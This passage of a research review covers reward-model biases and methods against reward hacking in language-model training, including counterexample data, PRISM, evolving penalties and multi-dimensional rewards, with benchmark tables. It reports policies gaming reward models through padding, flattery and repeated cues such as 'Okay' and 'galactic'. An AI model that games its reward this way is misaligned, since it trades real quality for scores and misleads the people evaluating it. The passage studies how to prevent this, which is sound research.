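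Correcting one bias can strengthen another. OffsetBias is a reward model built by training FsfairX further on data designed to reduce several biases, though not formatting bias. It preferred lists in 84% of the edited pairs, compared with 68.5% for FsfairX.

Bharadwaj and colleagues added counterexamples instead. They took pairs in which neither response had a given cue, asked GPT-4o to add it to the rejected response, and kept the original label. Further training on these pairs, mixed with ordinary ones, reduced average disagreement with people from 39.4% to 32.5% and left overall RewardBench scores almost unchanged.

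| Cue | Change in disagreement with people |
| --- | --- |
| Vagueness | −22.8 points |
| Jargon | −17.1 points |
| Length | −3.4 points |
| Flattery | +3.8 points |
| Structure | +4.7 points |

The two increases occurred because the cue always appears in the rejected response of each pair, so the reward model learns to score it lower, even where people like it. The reward models had already favoured structure about as often as people did, and flattery less often, so penalising these cues further moved the models away from human preferences. The random ties that Moya and colleagues propose should carry less of this risk, because they train the model to ignore the cue.

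PRISM, the method of Ye and colleagues, tries to correct several cues at once. It combines a decorrelation penalty with a term that subtracts a margin from each pair's reward gap. The margin is largest when the two responses have similar length, tone and other measured features. The reward model therefore gives more weight to pairs in which those features can't explain the label.

This margin's coefficient never exceeds 0.1, which would raise a pair's initial weight only from 0.500 to 0.525. The decorrelation penalty may therefore account for most of the method's effect.

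PRISM scored 87.8% on RewardBench, against 83.6% for an ordinary reward model built on Llama 3 8B and 87.0% for the best competing method. It had the highest average on RM-Bench, 71.0%, but scored only 46.9% on the hardest of three levels, below the 50% expected from guessing. Five of the twelve other models did better than PRISM at that level. Near-zero correlations with the measured cues evidently don't guarantee good rankings on difficult pairs. The method also relies on GPT-4o's ratings of the training responses, which adds cost and introduces GPT-4o's biases.

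Ye and colleagues tested how PRISM affects policies by using it to label pairs for DPO and to pick the best of eight sampled answers. In both uses, PRISM gave higher win rates than the other reward models they compared, with moderate answer lengths.

### Repairs during online training

A fixed repair covers only the cues someone already noticed. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026) looks for new cues while the policy trains. Every five steps, a large language model reads 32 recent answers with their rewards and may write one new penalty for a behaviour the reward model seems to reward. A smaller model checks every answer against the current list, and each match lowers the reward by 0.5. A penalty is removed from the list when no sampled answer triggers it.

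They trained a 35-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model for 200 steps with a variant of GRPO, once for clinical counselling and once for creative writing. External benchmarks measured quality. The final scores are averages over several checkpoints from the last 50 steps.

| Task and reward | Best benchmark score | Benchmark score at the end | Reward model's score at the end |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Counselling, reward model only | 3.69 | 3.39 | 1.00 |
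| Counselling, with penalties | 3.92 | 3.84 | 0.92 |
| Writing, reward model only | 58.9 | 56.0 | 12.19 |
| Writing, with penalties | 62.1 | 60.8 | 10.93 |

Training on the reward model alone led to over-optimisation. The penalties reduced the decline in benchmark scores but did not eliminate it. They also raised the best score, so stopping the run without penalties early would not have done as well.

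Some of the cues were single words. In counselling, the share of replies that began with "Okay" rose from almost zero to about 60%. In creative writing, nearly every story came to contain the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. Each reply or story may be good on its own, and a labeller who sees one pair at a time can't notice the repetition, so preference pairs are poorly suited to catching this kind of failure.

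By the end of training, more than 90% of the ordinarily trained policy's counselling replies showed at least one behaviour on the penalty list. Its replies averaged more than four such behaviours, while the penalised policy's averaged fewer than two. This comparison is biased towards the penalised policy, which was trained against the same list and judge, so the benchmark scores are better evidence.

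The method requires an extra model to check every training answer, and the list of penalties tends to grow because common behaviours rarely disappear. Baldo and colleagues report that retraining the reward model on the discovered behaviours, which would be simpler, didn't prevent reward hacking. Counterexamples may fail for the same reason in online training, where the policy can shift to cues they don't cover.

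*General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (Umer, Mohsin and colleagues, 2026) uses a reward model that compares answers along three learned dimensions, which roughly correspond to contrasts such as helpfulness against verbosity and accuracy against fluency. The policy writes eight answers to each prompt, and the method rescales their scores on each dimension to the same spread before combining them.

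Suppose two answers are scored on two equally weighted dimensions, and the padded answer leads by 10 on one and trails by 1 on the other. Adding the raw scores makes the padded answer a clear winner, but rescaling each dimension first makes the two differences cancel. However, rescaling also magnifies small, meaningless differences on a dimension where the answers are nearly equal.

A monitor also tracks how much each dimension contributes to the variation in scores. If one begins to dominate, the method reduces its weight and strengthens the KL penalty. The monitor uses the start of training as its baseline, so it could miss a cue that the reward model rewards steadily from the beginning.

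Starting from Llama 3 8B Instruct, the method reached a length-controlled win rate of 56.5% on AlpacaEval 2, with an average answer length of 1,600. GRPO with an ordinary reward model of the same size, trained on the same preference data, reached 41.9% with a length of 1,893. The method's raw win rate was also higher, at 48.3% compared with 40.5%, so the length adjustment doesn't explain all of the improvement.

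Umer and colleagues also list SimPO at 44.7%, but that result used PairRM's labels. SimPO's earlier result with ArmoRM's labels is within 3 points of the new method's, so most of the apparent advantage could come from a better labeller.

The improvement from a multi-dimensional reward seems to depend on keeping its dimensions separate during the policy update. Two other training methods, SPPO and GPO, used the same multi-dimensional reward models but combined the dimensions into a single score. In all four comparisons, their answers were longer and their length-controlled win rates lower than with ordinary reward models. In the most extreme case, average length rose from 1,969 to 3,249.
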